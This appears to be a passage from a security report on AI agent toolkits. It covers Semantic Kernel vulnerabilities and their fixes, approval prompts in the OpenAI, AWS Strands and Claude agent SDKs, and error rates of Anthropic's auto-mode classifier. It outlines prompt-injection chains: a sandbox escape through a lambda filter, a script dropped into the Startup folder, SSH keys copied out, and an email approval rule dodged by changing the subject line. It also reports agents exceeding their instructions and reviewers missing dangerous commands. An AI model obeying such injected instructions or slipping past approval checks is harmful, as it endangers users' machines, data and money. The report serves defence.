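The AST check accepted only a lambda, Python's short form of a function, and rejected names on a blocklist. Semantic Kernel also removed Python's built-in functions before it ran the line. Microsoft's researchers bypassed all three measures with code that fitted inside a valid lambda. The code needed no built-in functions because it started from an empty tuple, one of Python's basic values. It then searched the classes in memory for one that Python uses to import modules, used that class to load `os`, and ran a command.

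The blocklist lacked several names the attack used, including `system`, the function that ran the command. LangChain had put `system` on PALChain's first blocklist in 2023.

A single prompt opened the Calculator program on the researchers' computer. Unlike the smolagents demonstrations by JFrog and Eric-z, this attack went through a model, which followed the instruction and supplied the hostile text as a city. The researchers had built the agent themselves and used a local model, so the test doesn't show how often other models would do the same.

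The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the developer had built a search function on the in-memory store with its default filter. These are ordinary conditions for a search agent. Most people would not expect a hotel search to run Python, and it did not need to. A fixed function could have compared each hotel's city with the model's text without treating that text as code.

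### A repair with more than a longer blocklist

Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.39.4 of the Python package. According to its researchers, the filter now has four layers:

- It permits only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
- It permits calls only to functions on an allowlist.
- It blocks attributes that lead through Python's classes.
- It rejects every standalone name except the one that stands for the record, such as `x` in the hotel example.

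Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* describes only the attribute blocklist, based on the code change linked to the fix. The blocklist alone would repeat LangChain's mistake with PALChain. The other layers, which may have come from separate changes, matter more because a search filter needs only a tiny part of Python, and an allowlist can describe that part fairly completely.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), dated 19 February, also suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production. Microsoft (2026) rated the flaw 9.9 in its vulnerability entry of 10 March and listed it as not exploited. Its researchers still advised developers to look for unexpected programs started by the agent on any host that had run a vulnerable version, since upgrading doesn't remove an attacker who is already there.

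### CVE-2026-25592: a download function the model could call

Developers who want Semantic Kernel to run a model's Python can use SessionsPythonPlugin. The application stays on the host, and the plugin sends the code to Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a Microsoft cloud service that runs it in an isolated sandbox with its own files.

The plugin has functions, which run on the host, that let the application upload files to the sandbox and download files from it. In the .NET edition, the download function was accidentally marked as a tool for the model. The model could therefore choose which file to download and where to save it, and Semantic Kernel didn't check the path or the folder.

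Microsoft's researchers describe an attack in three steps:

1. An injected instruction makes the model run code that creates a malicious script in the sandbox, where it can't harm the host.
2. Another instruction makes the model call the download function and save the script in the host's Windows Startup folder.
3. Windows runs the script the next time the user signs in.

The toolkit itself brings the attacker's data out of the sandbox, as with the pickles in smolagents. The Startup folder matters mainly on personal computers, but on a server an attacker might overwrite the application's source code instead.

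The upload function had the reverse problem in both the .NET and Python editions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy the user's SSH keys into the sandbox. Code there could then read the keys and, if the sandbox had network access, send them to the attacker.

Microsoft removed the mark that made the download function available to the model, which stops the attack above. Developers can still call the function from their own code, so Microsoft also added checks on the destination. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592*, developers now have to list the folders the plugin may use for uploads and downloads. Uploads also require the `EnableDangerousFileUploads` setting. The folder list still limits the damage after a developer has turned uploads on, which the warning in the setting's name can't do.

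OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9 and lists .NET version 1.71.0 as the fix. Developers who can't upgrade can reject unexpected file paths by writing a function invocation filter, which Semantic Kernel runs whenever the agent calls a function. Microsoft (2024) announced the general release of these filters in November 2024, but each developer had to know that the file functions needed one.

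Microsoft's researchers tell only .NET users to upgrade for this flaw, although they mention the upload problem in Python. OSV also lists the Python package as vulnerable before 1.39.3. The search flaw remained until 1.39.4, so Python developers need at least that version to avoid both flaws.

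## Approval prompts in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS toolkits

Some agent tools run outside any sandbox, such as Semantic Kernel's download function or a tool that refunds a customer. OpenAI, AWS and Anthropic let developers guard such tools with approval prompts. By default, their toolkits treat shell commands very differently. Anthropic's research suggests that people who see many prompts miss most of the dangerous ones.

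### How OpenAI's SDK pauses a run

OpenAI added approvals to the Python edition of its Agents SDK in version 0.8.0, released in early 2026 (*pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*). Developers can require approval for every call to a tool by setting its `needs_approval` option to True. The default is False, which requires no approval. Developers can also supply a function that determines whether each call needs approval based on its arguments.

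In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent has a tool called `cancel_order` that always needs approval, and a user asks it to cancel order 123:

1. The model calls `cancel_order` with the number 123. The SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool.
2. The run stops and returns the pending call, together with the saved state of the run.
3. The application accepts or refuses the call, normally after showing it to a person.
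4. The application resumes the run from the saved state. If the person accepted, the SDK now cancels the order.

The harness can keep the paused run's state in a database until someone can answer the approval prompt. *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of OpenAI's SDK guide to approvals, advises developers to store a version number with the state because the agent's tools may change in the meantime.

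An approval normally covers one call. With `always_approve=True`, it covers every later call to the same tool in that run. This setting is reasonable for a tool that looks up the weather but dangerous for a shell, because a person who approves a command that lists a folder also approves a later one that deletes it.

### A rule that looks for one word

The support agent in OpenAI's guide has another tool, `send_email`, which takes a subject and a body. Its approval function asks for review only if the subject contains the word "refund":

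`"refund" in params.get("subject", "").lower()`

If the model writes an email with the subject "Refund for order 123", the function returns True and a person reads the email before it goes out. But a prompt injection in a customer's message could lead the model to write an email with the subject "Good news about your order" and a body that promises to return $900. The function would return False, and the SDK would send the email without approval. This would happen even if the body contained the word "refund", because the function checks only the subject. A harmless email with the subject "Our refund policy" would need approval.

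OpenAI presumably wrote this example to show how the setting works, but a developer who copied it would have a blocklist with one entry. A blocklist is worse for shell commands, where a rule that looks for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would miss files deleted with `find`.

A safer function requires review for every call except those it can identify as harmless, such as an email that matches a fixed template. Numbers are also easier to check than free text. If refunds go through their own tool, the function can require approval for any amount above $50. An agent can't get around that limit by changing its wording, although it could still issue several smaller refunds.

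### Interrupt and resume in Strands Agents

AWS's toolkit, Strands Agents, has a ready-made approval handler. In the example from Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files. When the model calls `delete_files`, the agent stops and returns an interrupt. The application shows the interrupt to a person, then calls the agent again with the interrupt's ID and the answer "yes". The agent then runs the tool.

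Once a developer adds this handler, it requires approval for every tool except those on an allowlist. This is safer than OpenAI's setting for each tool because tools added later will need approval too. The developer can let reviewers answer "trust" to skip later prompts for the same tool, but this is off by default. The developer can also make reviewers type "confirm" instead of "y", which might slow down someone who is accepting prompts out of habit.

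Developers who want more control can write a hook, a function that runs at a set point such as just before a tool call. In Strands Agents, if the model requests several calls at once and a hook interrupts only one, the others still run. For example, an upload may finish while a person is still deciding whether to allow a folder deletion requested in the same reply.

A hook can pause the whole batch instead. In the Python example, however, the reviewer sees only the names of the dangerous tools, as in "Approve running ['delete_files']?" The prompt doesn't show which files the agent is about to delete. Developers who copy the example should add each tool's arguments to the prompt.

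### A shell tool that no longer asks

In Strands' older package of community tools, those that ran shell commands, changed files or executed code required confirmation by default, according to Strands Agents. Developers could turn the prompts off with the environment variable `BYPASS_TOOL_CONSENT`.

The built-in tools that replace the community tools in Strands Agents have no confirmation prompt, so a developer who wants one has to add an interrupt. According to Strands Agents' autumn 2026 guide, *Migrate from the community tools package*, the new shell and Python tools also run on the host unless the developer supplies a sandbox, such as one based on Docker.

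A developer can switch to the new shell by changing only the line that imports it. The agent keeps working, so a developer who doesn't read the notes on each tool can lose the approval prompt without noticing. Strands states the change plainly and warns that the replacements are not equivalent. But an upgrade that removes a safeguard should require the developer to choose, as AutoGen did when it changed its default to Docker.

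The guide also retires a calculator tool that checked expressions against an allowlist. The shell replaces it by running Python with SymPy, the algebra library involved in one of LangChain's flaws. Strands tells developers to add a sandbox or their own checks if the expressions come from untrusted input.

### Six checks in the Claude Agent SDK

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK lets developers build agents on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic lists six checks for each tool call, any of which may settle it:

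1. Hooks written by the developer can refuse the call.
2. Deny rules refuse every call that matches them, even if a hook has allowed it.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to the developer's callback, a function named `canUseTool`.
4. The permission mode may accept the call. For example, `acceptEdits` accepts changes to files in the working directory, and `bypassPermissions` accepts almost everything.
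5. Allow rules accept matching calls.
6. The callback decides any remaining calls, usually by asking a person.

Suppose an agent tries to run a project's tests. No hook, deny rule or ask rule applies, and the default mode passes the command on to the allow rules. If an allow rule covers the command, it runs. Otherwise, the callback shows it to the user. Anthropic says the user can accept the command, edit it before accepting, accept it and save a rule for similar commands, or refuse it and tell the model why.

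If there is no callback, the default mode blocks any command that needs approval. The SDK still runs read-only shell commands and other calls that don't need approval.

Because the checks run in order, a call that an earlier step accepts usually never reaches the callback, so any safety checks in the callback don't run. The list of allowed tools also doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. An agent that lists only "Read" but uses `bypassPermissions` can still run shell commands. Anthropic advises developers to use a hook for any check that must always run.

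Rules also don't reliably restrict generated code. A developer can forbid changes to a folder of secrets, which blocks Claude's file tools and some recognisable shell commands. But the rule doesn't stop a script that the agent runs from opening the files directly. Anthropic refers developers to the operating system's protections to block such access.

### The optional sandbox

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a command and any programs it starts can change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved internet domains. Commands run without a prompt unless they try to go outside those limits, in which case Claude Code asks the user for permission.

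Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both network and file access. Hostile code could send out the user's SSH keys if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and then reach the network if it had unrestricted access to files.

This sandbox is optional and covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers run on the host. A flaw in an MCP server could therefore expose the host in the same way as CrewAI's JSON loader. A developer can isolate these as well by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

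### Shell commands under the default settings

For OpenAI, the table covers the SDK's ShellTool, which an ordinary agent can use without the newer sandbox features. The defaults in the table are from *Tools*, a copy of OpenAI's reference manual that includes the source code.

| Tool | Does it ask before a shell command? | Where does the command run? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ShellTool, local | No | Wherever the developer's own function runs it |
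| OpenAI's ShellTool, hosted | No, and the developer can't add a prompt | A container on OpenAI's servers |
| Strands Agents' built-in shell | No | On the host |
| Claude Agent SDK | It refuses the command unless something approves it or the command only reads | On the host |

Anthropic's default is the safest for a developer who gives an agent a shell on the host and changes nothing else. AWS's Strands runs whatever the model writes with the application's permissions, without requiring anyone's approval.

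OpenAI recommends human review for shell commands but leaves it off by default. The lack of review matters less for the hosted shell because commands run in a container that can't reach the developer's files, and developers can block its network access or limit it to approved addresses, according to *ツール*, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide to tools.

### How carefully people review

In March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an automatic classifier. Around that time, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting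 work. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since some rejected plans are surely safe but not what the user wanted, but they still suggest that people read plans more closely than commands.

Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole interpreter, such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because an interpreter can run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips almost all prompts.

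The best evidence comes from a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

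Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer with a production database might read more carefully. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that more careful reviewers would probably have narrowed it without closing it.

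Sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the company's October 2025 engineering post. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have 8. Anthropic doesn't say whether people reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully. Even if they were as alert as the testers were early in a session, they would miss about five in six dangerous commands. The sandbox therefore helps mainly by limiting what a wrongly accepted command can do.

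### How the automatic classifier errs

The text shown to a reviewer can be misleading, so Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, where the agent might argue that a command is safe, and the results of earlier tool calls, where a prompt injection would usually appear.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower stage reasons about the call and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates in its March post:

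| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from employees' work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to steal data missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares users many needless interruptions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

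Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic says the classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment.

In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it. The results are more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review in Codex reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Applications built with the Agents SDK don't get that review by default, so their developers have to add their own.

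Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The Claude Agent SDK still starts in its default mode, which refuses unapproved commands. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode's classifier doesn't eliminate risk, and tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

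### When to ask and when to isolate

Approvals work best for actions that are rare, easy to read and hard to undo. An approval prompt for cancelling order 123 fits on one line, and a person who knows the customer can judge it in seconds. A sandbox would not stop a mistaken cancellation, because the agent is supposed to be able to cancel orders.

Approval prompts are less useful for generated code, because an agent may write dozens of programs in an hour and few people would read them all. Reading them might not help much either. Eric-z's escape from the smolagents interpreter took eight lines of fairly ordinary Python, which many developers would have approved. A container or virtual machine limits the damage from such a program whether or not anyone reads it.

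A retailer's agent might write 200 short programs a day to check price lists, and also issue three refunds. If it needs approval for every program and refund, someone faces 203 prompts a day and will soon stop reading them. If the programs run in a sandbox with no network access, only the refunds need approval, and each prompt can show the customer's name and the amount. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly recommends human approval for ambiguous or high-risk actions and separate limits on files, networks and identities.

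Someone also has to answer approval prompts. PraisonAI's scripts for autonomous agents avoided this need by turning the prompts off. OpenAI tells developers to block the action if a review times out. OpenAI's SDK and Strands can both save a paused run, so a refund that needs approval at 3 a.m. can wait until staff arrive.
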